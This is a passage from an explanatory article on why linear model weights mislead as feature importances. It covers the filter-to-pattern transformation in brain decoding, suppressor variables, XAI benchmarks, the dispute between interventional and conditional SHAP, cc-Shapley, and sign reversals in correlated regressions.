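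- Var(w·x) = 1 × 2.67 + 2 × 0 = 2.67.
- a = (2.67, 0) / 2.67 = (1, 0).

The noise feature, which had the larger weight, gets an entry of exactly zero.

The transformation also corrects the opposite error, where a weight map omits a place that carries the signal. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that a fitting procedure may select only one of two almost equally informative voxels. In the earlier example of a feature and its noisy copy, the weights were (1, 0). When the original rises by one unit, the copy also rises by one unit on average, so the pattern is (1, 1) and both places appear on the pattern map.

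The filter and the pattern have the same direction if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, because multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix then only rescales it. If the features are uncorrelated but their variances differ, each entry of the pattern is the weight multiplied by that feature's variance, so the zeros and signs still agree. Standardising the features removes the differences in variance but not the correlations, and Haufe and colleagues write that real brain recordings hardly ever have uncorrelated channels. Electrical activity spreads as it passes through the head, so neighbouring scalp electrodes record overlapping mixtures of the same sources.

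### Which map finds the signal

Nobody knows the true pattern in a living brain, so Haufe and colleagues first simulated one. They arranged 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, with opposite signs, and a distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. The signal made up 10% of the data, the distractor 60% and random noise the other 30%. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each, with different noise correlations every time, and trained logistic regression to distinguish two classes. They did this with no penalty on the weights, with an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero, and with an L2 penalty, which shrinks all of them.

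| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the class | 0.87 |
| Covariance of each channel with the class | 0.96–0.99 |
| Patterns computed from the weights | 0.96–0.99 |

All the weight maps showed large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. The decoders used that corner to subtract the distractor from the upper left. These weights hardly changed from one dataset to the next, so they would have passed a significance test. Replication therefore does not protect against mistaking such weights for signal.

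The simulation favours the patterns because Haufe and colleagues generated the data with the same kind of linear forward model that the transformation assumes. The plain covariance of each channel with the class did as well as the patterns, so a researcher who only wanted this map wouldn't have needed a decoder. Correlation did worse than covariance because it also depends on how noisy a channel is. In the upper left corner, the distractor masked the signal, even though the signal was as strong there as in the lower left.

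Some researchers hoped to make weight maps readable by forcing most of the weights to zero. In the simulation, the sparse weights came closer to the truth than the unpenalised ones but did worse than the L2 weights, which had no zeros. A sparse filter does not imply a sparse pattern, or vice versa. The noisy copy has a sparse filter, (1, 0), even though the signal is present in both features, while the two-feature classifier has a filter without zeros, (1, 2), for a signal present in only one. A researcher who believes that few brain areas are active should apply the penalty to the pattern, which Haufe and colleagues do by adding it to the regression of the features on the output. A penalty on the weights can still help when data are scarce, because it may improve the decoder and therefore the pattern computed from it.

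For a test on real data, Haufe and colleagues used five minutes of EEG from a person sitting in a parked car with closed eyes. At rest, several brain networks produce alpha rhythms, oscillations of about 8 to 13 cycles per second. An algorithm found the combinations of the 59 electrodes in which these rhythms stood out most, and the researchers examined the best five. The results can be checked against physics, because a small patch of active cortex acts like a tiny electric dipole, and a model of the head predicts the voltages it would cause across the scalp. The best single dipole matched each of the five patterns with a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with only 0.27 to 0.56 for the filters.

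The dipoles fitted to the patterns lay in the central and occipital (back of the head) regions, where earlier research had located alpha rhythms. The dipoles fitted to the filters all lay at the surface of the brain. The largest filter weights were at central electrodes for all five rhythms, although three of the rhythms came from the back of the head. The low figures don't mean that the filters were bad at extracting the rhythms. A filter specifies how to combine the electrode signals, so there is no reason for it to look like an electric field, and Haufe and colleagues call it conceptually wrong to fit a dipole to one.

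Grootswagers and colleagues applied the transformation to MEG recordings of 20 volunteers who judged whether pictures showed animate or inanimate objects. The pattern was strongest around the back of the head 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared and around the sides at 300 milliseconds. This order matches the known path of visual information through the brain and was harder to see in the raw weights.

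### Are misleading weights common?

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) argue in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience* that the concern is exaggerated, because the examples of Haufe and colleagues were special cases with weak signals. They took five minutes of resting activity recorded by electrodes inside the skull of one patient with epilepsy, and kept the 38 electrodes with clean recordings. They divided the recording into trials, assigned each at random to an imaginary condition A or B, and added an artificial response to the A trials. The noise was therefore real, and they knew which electrodes contained the signal. They varied the strength of the response from one to eight times the noise level, and the number of electrodes containing it from 2 to 38.

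Two linear classifiers, one of which selected whole electrodes, gave high weights to electrodes without signal only when the response was weak, and these electrodes rarely ranked in the top ten. For the standard classifier, the similarity between the weights and the true signal (1 would be a perfect match in shape) averaged 0.66 across individual time points and 0.84 when the researchers summarised the weights for each electrode. Testing the electrodes one at a time also produced false positives when the response was strong. These errors matter because researchers often judge weight maps against such tests.

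This is good evidence that weight maps aren't always misleading, but the conditions were favorable. Few electrodes can be false positives when most carry the signal, whereas a list of ten must include at least eight false positives if only two carry it. Real recordings are closer to the second case, since Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda estimate that 2% to 20% of electrodes respond selectively to human faces. They also concede that it is hard to know how strong and widespread the signal is in a given experiment, which a reader would have to know before trusting the weights. They did not report how the patterns performed on the same data.

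### Do the maps repeat in other people?

The transformation has become routine. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025) states the usual rule, that researchers can interpret the weights of encoding models directly but have to transform those of decoding models. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies the transformation to connections between brain regions. *Neuroanatomy Reflects Individual Variability in Impulsivity in Youth* gives two reasons for using it, interpretability and reliability. The evidence on reliability comes from studies that split a group of people in half, train the same decoder on each half and compare the maps.

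In *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, Tian and Zalesky (2021) repeatedly sampled 400 young adults, split each sample into halves of 200, and trained linear models on each half to predict cognitive scores from 70,500 connections. Each connection is the correlation between the activity of two brain regions at rest. They measured agreement between the two halves' maps with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for identical maps and about 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement between the raw weights averaged 0.01 to 0.25, depending on the model and the score. After the transformation, it averaged 0.18 to 0.39 for the three regression models.

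Agreement between the transformed maps also varied much more from split to split, with a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30, against 0.02 to 0.09 for the raw weights. This is probably because multiplying by the covariance matrix emphasises the few directions in which thousands of connections vary together, so two maps may agree or disagree almost everywhere at once. In a typical split, the transformed map for fluid intelligence gave positive values to the temporal cortex in one half of the sample, while in the other half the prefrontal cortex and the striatum stood out instead, so a neuroscientist would have interpreted the two maps differently.

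Earlier studies had reported far better agreement because they compared maps from the folds of a cross-validation. In ten-fold cross-validation, each model trains on nine tenths of the people, so any two models share eight ninths of their training data. Tian and Zalesky's weights agreed at above 0.98 when compared across folds, but agreed poorly when the same kind of model was trained on separate groups of people.

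Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023) suspected that the samples were too small. In *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, they used scans of 5,260 children to predict 36 measures of cognition, personality and mental health, again from connections between brain regions. The results below are for kernel ridge regression, which predicts a child's score from the scores of children with similar connections. The researchers could convert this model into an ordinary linear model.

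| | Correlation of predicted and actual scores | Agreement of raw weights | Agreement of transformed weights | Agreement of one-at-a-time associations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Personality | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Mental health | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

The raw weights were unreliable even with about 2,630 children in each half. Transformed weights from samples of only 200 children were more repeatable than these raw weights. The transformed weights also agreed well across different kinds of model, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.97.

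Maps from different samples can agree and still be wrong. Chen and colleagues show that a map's expected squared error is the sum of its squared bias and its variance. Good agreement between samples means that the variance is low, but the bias can still be high. For example, a program that output the same brain map for every dataset would be perfectly reliable, even if the map were wrong. For mental health, the predictions explained about half a percent of the variation in the scores, yet the transformed maps agreed at 0.53. For cognition, ordinary ridge regression predicted better than kernel ridge regression (0.25 against 0.16), but its transformed map was less repeatable (0.68 against 0.75).

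Bias matters more now that some researchers treat transformed maps as a reference. *Multilayer meta-matching*, which adapts models trained on large datasets to a small one, uses transformed weights from a full dataset as a "pseudo ground truth" for judging other models' maps. This is sensible for testing whether a small sample can reproduce what a large one shows, but it would not reveal any systematic error in the large sample's map.

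### A pattern is only as good as its decoder

The two-feature example shows how such an error can arise. Suppose a penalty on the weights is so strong that the classifier uses only x₁. The filter is then (1, 0), which happens to match the true pattern. The computed pattern is (3.27, −0.30) / 3.27 = (1, −0.09), which wrongly gives the noise feature x₂ a nonzero entry. That entry is small only because x₂ fluctuates little.

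The formula correctly describes how x₂ varies with the decoder's output. But that output still contains the disturbance that x₂ would have cancelled, so every feature that shares the disturbance appears on the map. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking how accurately a decoder predicts before interpreting its pattern, and Grootswagers and colleagues repeat this advice. It would be awkward for many brain-behaviour studies, because their predictions are only slightly better than chance.

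A strong L2 penalty has a similar effect, even though it never sets a weight to exactly zero. As the penalty grows, the filter turns towards the plain difference between the class averages, here (3, 0), and the pattern again approaches (1, −0.09). In general, the pattern becomes the class difference smoothed by the covariance of the data. Smoothing tends to make a map more repeatable, which may partly explain why the transformed weights of Chen and colleagues agreed better than the one-at-a-time associations.

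### What the pattern leaves out

If a least-squares decoder has no penalty, its pattern can be computed without training it. The decoder's weights are w = Cov(x)⁻¹Cov(x, y), where y is the target. Multiplying by Cov(x) to get the pattern cancels the inverse and leaves Cov(x, y), the covariance of each feature with the target, up to a constant. In the two-feature example, this is (1.5, 0), which has the same direction as (1, 0). The transformation therefore removes the information in the weights about how the features work together to improve predictions.

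Haufe and colleagues acknowledge this and say that such a decoder makes the results no more interpretable than an analysis of one feature at a time. The equality is only approximate for logistic regression and for decoders with a penalty. It also does not apply where there is no target, as in the EEG recording of the resting person, where an algorithm had to find the rhythms before anyone could ask where they appeared.

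The loss matters most to people who build brain-computer interfaces. Suppose an engineer wants to make a headset cheaper by removing the sensors with the smallest entries in the pattern. In the two-feature example, the engineer would remove x₂ first, although the classifier makes far more errors without it. The weight of 2 would have been a better guide because it reflects what x₂ adds for a decoder that already has x₁, whereas the pattern shows only the linear part of the marginal association.

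Some studies therefore report a second measure. *Predicting long-term outcome in anorexia nervosa* trains a classifier on measurements of brain structure and gives its activation pattern, but also computes permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling one feature's values reduces the classifier's performance, to identify features whose information isn't also available from others. Shuffling x₂ would make many of the two-feature classifier's decisions wrong, so the two measures together would show that x₂ matters to the classifier even though it has no association with the class.

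Another option is the searchlight, which trains a separate small decoder on the voxels around each point in the brain and maps each decoder's accuracy instead of its weights. It still benefits from combining neighbouring voxels, but its map is blurrier. A searchlight that covered both x₁ and x₂ would be right 99% of the time, but would show only that the information is somewhere in that area.

### What neither map shows about causes

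A surgeon needs to know what would happen to a function if a piece of tissue were removed, which is a causal question. In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) worked out which causal conclusions brain maps allow. They call a feature relevant for encoding if it is associated with the experimental condition, and relevant for decoding if it still adds information about the condition once all the other features are known. In a linear setting, relevance for encoding corresponds roughly to a nonzero entry in the pattern, and relevance for decoding to a nonzero weight.

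Suppose the experimenter chooses a stimulus at random and then records the brain. Nothing in the brain can have influenced the choice, so any feature that is associated with the stimulus must be an effect of it. A weight allows no such conclusion, as two small cases show:

- The stimulus and a separate process x₂ both affect x₁, which makes x₁ a collider, much as in the two-feature example. So x₂ is relevant for decoding, although the stimulus has no effect on it.
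- The stimulus affects x₁, and x₁ in turn affects x₂. Once x₁ is known, x₂ adds nothing, so it is irrelevant for decoding, although it is a real effect of the stimulus.

The pattern loses its advantage when the brain activity comes before the thing to be predicted, as when researchers predict which hand a person is about to move. They cannot assign the movement at random, so an area may be associated with it because the area helps to produce it or because some other process drives both. Weichwald and colleagues conclude that only an encoding model in an experiment with stimuli supports an unambiguous causal reading on its own.

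This weakens the surgeon example that Haufe and colleagues use to introduce their method. A correct pattern from an experiment with stimuli marks tissue that the stimulus affects, but some of that tissue may receive the signal without contributing to the function, and removing it would not harm the patient. The surgeon needs to know how the tissue affects behaviour, and for that question a pattern gives only a correlation. The pattern still helps the surgeon avoid the cruder mistake of sparing an area that contains only noise.

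Together, the two kinds of relevance can reveal more than either does alone. If a randomly chosen stimulus affects a feature, but the feature adds nothing to decoding once the others are known, the effect must have reached it through the others. Weichwald and colleagues applied this reasoning to EEG from people instructed either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They found evidence that the instruction directly affected rhythms over the sensorimotor cortex, the visual cortex or both, and that areas such as the precuneus and the anterior cingulate cortex responded only through other cortical processes. These effects are direct only relative to what the researchers recorded, since an unrecorded process may lie between the instruction and a rhythm.

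## Other explanation methods applied to the same two-feature problem

Ranking the features by their weights in the rule x₁ + 2x₂ puts the noise feature, x₂, first. Most explanation methods are more elaborate than that, but when Wilming and colleagues worked out what more than a dozen methods return for a linear classifier of this kind, most of them still gave x₂ a nonzero score.

### Methods that fall back on the weights

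For a linear model, several popular methods reduce to the weights, or to the weights times the feature values. We can see this in the earlier case, where x₁ = −0.3, x₂ = 0.8 and the score is −0.3 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.3. The baseline is (0, 0) because both features average zero over the whole dataset.

- Gradient × input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the feature's value. The gradient is w, so feature j gets w_j x_j, which is −0.3 for x₁ and 1.6 for x₂.
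- Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along it, and multiplies the average by the change in each feature. The gradient is constant, so feature j gets w_j(x_j − baseline_j), again −0.3 and 1.6.
- SHAP with independent features measures how the expected score changes when feature j takes its actual value. The other features contribute equally before and after, so they cancel and leave w_j(x_j − mean_j), once more −0.3 and 1.6.
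- LIME fits its linear surrogate to scores that are already linear here, so if its samples scatter equally in all directions, it approximately recovers w up to a common factor.
- The nearest counterfactual is the closest point at which the decision flips. The shortest route to the boundary w·x = 0 runs along w, so feature j changes by −f(x)w_j/(w·w). Here x₁ falls by 0.26 and x₂ by 0.52.

All five give x₂ the larger score. (The formula that Wilming and colleagues print for integrated gradients contains squared feature values, which can't be right for a linear model, because the scores would no longer add up to the difference in output. They are correct that x₂ gets a nonzero score, except when its value equals the baseline's.)

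The axioms behind integrated gradients rule out a score of zero for x₂. One of them, sensitivity, requires a nonzero score for a feature when an input differs from its baseline only in that feature and the two outputs differ. The inputs (0, 0.8) and (0, 0) differ only in x₂, and their outputs are 1.6 and 0. Any method that satisfies the axiom must therefore give x₂ a nonzero score, which the statistical association property forbids. Haufe and colleagues accept such axioms as sanity checks but object that they don't define what makes an explanation correct.

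### Removal and shuffling tests

Researchers often check an explanation by removing the features it ranks highly. If the model then predicts worse, they call the explanation "faithful". Pixel flipping, for example, removes an image's pixels in order of importance. Permutation importance, which one of the brain studies used, shuffles a feature's values instead.

| Change to the data | Accuracy of x₁ + 2x₂ |
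|---|---|
| None | 99.0% |
| Set x₂ to zero | 93.1% |
| Shuffle x₂ | 88.1% |
| Set x₁ to zero, or shuffle it | 50.0% |

Shuffling x₂ harms the model's predictions more than setting it to zero. Setting x₂ to zero leaves all the noise of x₁, which has a variance of 1.02. Shuffling also gives each case another case's correction, which raises the variance by 0.60 to 1.62. Some versions of the test retrain the model after each removal, but x₂ still gets a nonzero score, because the best classifier that uses x₁ alone is also right 93.1% of the time.

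An explanation that assigns importance to x₂ therefore passes the test, while one that assigns it zero importance seems incomplete. Haufe and colleagues conclude that these tests have the same limitations as the methods they are meant to evaluate.

The tests don't support the ranking that the weights give, though. Removing x₁ lowers accuracy by 49 percentage points and removing x₂ lowers it by only 6, so a list with x₁ at the top would score higher on a test that rewards the fastest drop in accuracy. The test still rewards pointing at noise further down the list. If the data also included a feature x₃ that was unrelated to everything else, a list would score higher with x₂ above x₃, even though neither feature carries any information about the class by itself.

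### Methods that give the noise feature zero

The partial dependence plot for x₂ has a slope of 2, while the conditional-mean plot, or M-plot, is flat. A partial dependence plot sets x₂ to a chosen value in every case, leaves x₁ unchanged and averages the outputs. Because x₁ averages zero, the result is 2x₂. An M-plot averages the output only over cases that actually have the chosen value of x₂. In those cases x₁ averages −2x₂, so the average output is −2x₂ + 2x₂ = 0.

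Wilming and colleagues found three other methods that give x₂ zero:

- the pattern, which is (1, 0) here;
- FIRM (the feature importance ranking measure), which is the standard deviation of the conditional-mean curve, and so is zero when the curve is flat;
- one version of a Shapley method that divides up R², the share of the target's variance that a regression explains.

The R² result depends on the shortcut of reusing the full model's weights for every subset of features. R² equals the sum, over all features, of each standardised weight times that feature's correlation with the target. This correlation is zero for x₂, so with the weights fixed, x₂ adds nothing and x₁ gets credit for all 84% of the variance explained. The original method instead fits a new regression to each subset, so adding x₂ to x₁ raises R² from 69% to 84%. Since x₂ explains nothing when it comes first, its score is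 the average of zero and that gain, or about 8 percentage points.

Wilming and colleagues attribute the zeros to the use of the training data's statistics, including the correlations between features. A method that takes only the model as input cannot get this right, because it would return the same scores for the invented dataset described earlier, which led to the same rule.

Covariance can change the result of a method that otherwise follows the weights. The nearest counterfactual above used ordinary distance, which treats all directions equally. If distance instead accounts for the covariance, so that moves count as shorter in directions where the data vary more, the shortest route runs along Cov(x)w, which is the direction of the pattern. The counterfactual for (−0.3, 0.8) is then (−1.6, 0.8), with x₂ unchanged.

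These methods succeed because they relate x₂ to the output or the target without holding x₁ fixed. They therefore measure marginal association, which can mislead someone with a different question. For the stairwell lamp with two switches, the conditional-mean plot of each switch is flat, even though flipping either switch changes the lamp. In the example of a feature and its noisy copy, the model ignores the copy, but the copy's conditional-mean plot slopes upwards because the copy rises with the original.

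### A benchmark with 64 features

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested whether the problem persists with more features. They reused the 8 × 8 layout of the brain simulation described earlier, in which a distractor covers part of the signal. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, from 0 to 8% of the data, with the rest split equally between the distractor and random noise. They trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset and kept the other 200 for validation. Accuracy was at chance with no signal and nearly perfect at the highest strength.

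The main measure of success was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen pixel with signal gets a higher score than a randomly chosen pixel without signal. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

LIME and two shuffling methods levelled off at about 0.6, even when the classifier was almost always right. SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation and its generalisation, deep Taylor decomposition, did moderately well. Relevance propagation passes a network's output score backwards and divides it among the inputs. The pattern and FIRM came close to 1 at the highest signal strength, as did PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which build patterns into the backward pass. The shuffling methods and relevance propagation gave much more importance to the upper right corner, which contained no signal, than to the lower left, which contained signal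 and no distractor.

For explanations of single images, PatternNet and PatternAttribution again came first. The plain gradient, which is just the model's weights, came next, ahead of some more elaborate methods, including relevance propagation. A harder version placed the signal only in the upper left corner, where the distractor covered it. In this version, the methods that credit suppressors became much less precise in their top-ranked pixels.

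The benchmark counts a pixel as important only if it is associated with the class, so it favours methods that measure this association. The single-image maps of PatternNet and PatternAttribution closely matched their maps for the whole dataset and barely resembled the images they were supposed to explain, so they may have reflected the dataset more than the individual decision. Wilming and colleagues do not claim that their numbers hold elsewhere, and say that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate.

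### The dispute over Shapley values

SHAP did only moderately well even though the benchmark used a setting that accounts for correlations between features, so using the covariance is evidently not enough for a good result.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To apply them to a model, one reveals the features of a case one by one, records how much each revelation changes the model's expected output, and averages the changes over all possible orders. The dispute is about what to assume for the features that are still hidden. One can draw them from their overall distribution, as if they were independent of the known features, or from the cases that match the known features. The first version is called interventional or marginal SHAP, and the second observational or conditional SHAP. For the case (−0.3, 0.8), they give:

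| | Independent draws | Matching cases |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score, nothing known | 0 | 0 |
| Expected score, x₁ known | −0.3 | −0.49 |
| Expected score, x₂ known | 1.6 | 0 |
| Score, both known | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | −0.3 | 0.41 |
| Shapley value of x₂ | 1.6 | 0.89 |

With matching cases, x₂ gets no credit when it comes first, because knowing it alone doesn't change the expected score. When it comes second, it raises the expected score from −0.49 to 1.3. Averaging the two orders gives x₂ a credit of 0.89, still more than twice that of x₁, even though x₂ is noise. Conditioning on correlated features uses feature combinations that occur in the data, but it also brings in the association between x₂ and the class that exists only once x₁ is known.

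Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, defining it with matching cases but using independent draws as an approximation that was easier to compute. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* argues that the approximation is the right definition, and that trying to improve SHAP by modelling the correlations is a mistake. Its example is the model f = x₁ with a second feature, x₂, that always equals x₁. Both are 0 or 1 with equal probability, so when both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. Matching cases split this equally, giving x₂ 0.25 even though the model doesn't use it, while independent draws give x₂ zero.

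The argument is that a model's inputs cause its output, so one should ask what happens when someone changes one input and leaves the others alone. This is convincing if the question is about the model. The experiments add little support, because they treat w_j(x_j − mean_j) as the correct answer for a linear model, and independent draws give exactly this formula.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* argues that the choice between independent draws, which are true to the model, and matching cases, which are true to the data, depends on the purpose. Its example of a purpose that calls for independent draws is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. The researchers trained logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and then set each applicant's features to their averages one at a time, in the order of their Shapley values. The predicted log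 odds of default fell much faster with the order from independent draws. This follows almost directly from arithmetic, because in a linear model a feature's Shapley value from independent draws is exactly the change in score from setting that feature to its average. The test also didn't measure whether the applicant would become more likely to repay.

For the second purpose, they used gene activity measured in patients with leukaemia. They simulated each patient's response to a drug as the summed activity of 40 of 1,000 genes plus noise, then fitted a lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many weights to zero. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional SHAP. When several genes are correlated, a lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, and conditional SHAP gives some of the credit to the dropped genes.

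This result supports conditional SHAP less than it appears to, because the 40 genes were by construction the only ones with nonzero true weights. Interventional SHAP would have found them perfectly if the lasso had estimated the weights correctly, so conditional SHAP was compensating for a poor estimate. An elastic net, whose penalty spreads weight across correlated genes, achieved similar results with interventional SHAP. It took seconds to fit, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. The two-feature classifier already has the best possible weights, so there is no estimation error for conditional SHAP to correct.

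Conditional SHAP can also reveal indirect reliance on a feature the model never receives. In the same paper, a linear model predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people from their age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index wasn't an input, but conditional SHAP gave it importance because it correlates with the inputs. This could help someone who suspects that a model reconstructs a sensitive attribute from other features, although the researchers acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis can detect that too.

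*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the two versions controversial and calculates both. Reyero Lobo and colleagues report a more basic objection by Verdinelli and Wasserman, that an average over so many combinations of features does not correspond to anything tangible, such as a percentage of variance explained. For example, the 0.89 above is the average of 0 and 1.79, each of which has a clearer meaning than the average.

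### Adding causal knowledge

In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe argue that no method can remove the misleading association using observations alone, because the same data can arise from different causes. They therefore use a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. Their main example is a set of invented equations for diabetes:

- BMI averages 25, with a standard deviation of 5.
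- The log odds of diabetes are −2 + 0.1 × (BMI − 25), so a higher BMI means a higher risk.
- Average blood sugar is 5 + 0.01 × BMI², plus 10 if the person has diabetes, plus a little noise.
- Current blood glucose also rises with BMI and diabetes, and depends on average blood sugar.

The units are unrealistic, but the direction of each effect is plausible, except perhaps the last. Conventional Shapley values for this problem tend to be negative when BMI is high, which would imply that being overweight protects people from diabetes.

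Comparing two people shows why. Before any blood test, a person with a BMI of 20 has an 8% risk of diabetes, and a person with a BMI of 37 has a 31% risk. Suppose both have an average blood sugar of 19. At a BMI of 20, the expected reading is 9 without diabetes and 19 with it, so the first person almost certainly has diabetes. At a BMI of 37, the expected reading is about 19 without diabetes and 29 with it, so the second person's high BMI accounts for the reading, and they almost certainly don't have diabetes. Blood sugar is a collider here, like x₁ in the two-feature problem.

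With three features there are six orders in which to reveal them. BMI comes first in two, after glucose alone in one, after average blood sugar alone in one, and last in two. Its Shapley value is therefore

⅓ × (effect alone) + ⅙ × (effect given glucose) + ⅙ × (effect given average blood sugar) + ⅓ × (effect given both).

The first term is positive when BMI is high, but the others can be negative and outweigh it.

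The cc-Shapley value ("causal context") keeps these fractions but changes how the other features enter. Instead of observing that a person's blood sugar is 19, one imagines setting it to 19 from outside. For feature x_j and a set S of other features, the effect becomes

E[y | x_j, do(S)] − E[y | do(S)],

where E is the expected value, y is the target, and do(S) means that someone sets the features in S by intervention. Blood sugar that someone has set artificially is no longer evidence about diabetes, so it cannot turn a high BMI into evidence against it. In the invented equations, changing blood sugar or glucose affects neither BMI nor diabetes. All four terms are therefore the same, and the cc-Shapley value of BMI equals its effect alone. The overall rate of diabetes is about 13%, so a BMI of 37 gets +0.18 and a BMI of 20 gets −0.05.

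BMI still helps to interpret the blood tests, but the tests now get the credit. The same would happen in the two-feature problem if x₂ caused the noise in x₁. x₂ would get a value of zero, and its help in removing the noise from x₁ would count towards x₁.

Earlier attempts to add causes to Shapley values don't achieve this. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) intervenes on the features but still explains the model's output. If two features are correlated only because of a common cause, such as a heartbeat that reaches both sensors, its values match those from independent draws, and x₂ would again get 1.6. Another variant, do-Shapley, assigns importance only to causes of the target. If the target is diabetes, which raises blood glucose, glucose gets no importance, even though a doctor would use it to detect the disease.

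Martin and Haufe also generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each and measured how one feature's coefficient changed when they added a second feature. Where the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it often changed the coefficient a lot, while setting it by intervention left the coefficient almost unchanged. An algorithm inferred the causal graphs from the data, which is possible for linear systems with non-Gaussian noise but not in general. For a test on real measurements of eight proteins, they took the graph from earlier biological research. The cc-Shapley values stayed closer than conventional Shapley values to the associations measured one protein at a time, but there were no independently known answers to check them against.

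cc-Shapley gives zero to a feature with no marginal association if the graph is "faithful", meaning that features are independent only where the graph implies it. The stairwell lamp violates this condition, because each switch controls the lamp but is statistically independent of it. Each switch gets a cc-Shapley value of +0.25 or −0.25, which breaks the statistical association property but is the better answer.

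The method requires someone to know the causal graph, and it assumes that no unrecorded variable influences two of the recorded ones, though a stray heartbeat could easily do so. The number of feature sets doubles with every added feature, and each set requires training two new models. The values also no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. Because they describe the target instead of a particular model's output, they can't be used to detect the sensor faults discussed earlier. For BMI, the method only recovers the effect that a plot of diabetes rates against BMI would have shown, so it is most useful when a feature's importance depends on the features it acts together with, as with the two switches.

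## Regression with correlated features and changed units

Weights can mislead even when every feature is informative, most simply because they depend on the choice of units. Suppose a company predicts delivery times in minutes, and each extra kilometre adds 2 minutes. The weight on distance is 0.002 if the company records distance in metres and 2 if it uses kilometres. Switching to kilometres changes no prediction, but it could move distance from the bottom of a ranking by weight to the top. Contributions don't have this problem, because they are the same number of minutes in either unit.

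*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) treats a larger weight as a larger contribution only if the features are normalised. The usual way to do this is to standardise the coefficients by multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation and dividing by the target's standard deviation. The result is the change in the prediction, in standard deviations of the target, when the feature rises by one standard deviation.

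Standardising removes the units but makes the coefficient depend on the spread of the sample. Suppose each kilometre adds 2 minutes to a delivery in two towns, and everything else that affects delivery times has a standard deviation of 5 minutes in both. The standardised coefficient is 0.89 in a sprawling town, where distances have a standard deviation of 5 km, and 0.37 in a compact one, where it is 1 km. King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, and Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986), in *The Fallacy of Employing Standardized Regression Coefficients and Correlations as Measures of Effect*, warned against standardised coefficients for this reason. These coefficients don't measure the effect of a kilometre, but they are still useful to a manager who wants to know how much of the variation in one town's delivery times comes from distance (80% in the sprawling town and 14% in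 the compact one).

Raw weights can also depend on the sample if the true relation is curved. Lin, Hou and colleagues point out in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026) that the best linear approximation can change when the distribution of the features does. For example, if the target is x², the best straight line has a slope of 1 when x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 3 when x is spread evenly between 1 and 2.

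### A positive correlation and a negative weight

In a hypothetical set of house sales, price has a correlation of 0.6 with floor area and 0.3 with the number of bedrooms. Floor area and bedrooms have a correlation of 0.7 with each other. If all three are standardised, the least-squares weights are

- floor area: (0.6 − 0.3 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.39/0.51 = 0.76
- bedrooms: (0.3 − 0.6 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) = −0.12/0.51 = −0.24

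Houses with more bedrooms sell for more, yet the number of bedrooms has a negative weight. If bedrooms were related to price only through floor area, their correlation with price would be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. It is actually 0.3, so among houses with the same floor area, those with more bedrooms tend to sell for less, perhaps because the rooms are smaller. When all the correlations are positive, the weaker feature has a negative weight if the correlation between the features exceeds the ratio of their correlations with the target, here 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

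The statistical association property allows this because it doesn't restrict the sign of a score. The pattern used in brain decoding would be proportional to (0.6, 0.3), with both entries positive. A buyer comparing two houses of the same size needs the −0.24, and someone guessing a price from the number of bedrooms alone needs the 0.3.

Analysts usually check for this kind of problem with the variance inflation factor (VIF). For each feature, it is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of that feature's variance that the other features explain. It is also how many times larger the variance of the estimated weight is than it would be if the feature were uncorrelated with the others. Common thresholds for concern are 5 and 10. Here the VIF is 1/0.51, or about 2. The VIF depends only on the features, while a sign reversal also depends on the target, so a low VIF can't rule one out.

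A weight changed sign at an even lower VIF, 1.10, in Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models*. They studied phrases such as "pick up" in Whisper, a speech recognition model. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to detect "up" in Whisper's internal activations, including where it forms part of a longer word. They then used regression to predict the classifier's logit for the "up" in 1,460 phrases from how frequent each phrase is and how predictable "up" is after the verb. In the decoder, the part of Whisper that produces the text, frequency had a weight of −0.09 when the regression left out predictability and +0.05 when it included it. The correlation between the two predictors was only 0.31.

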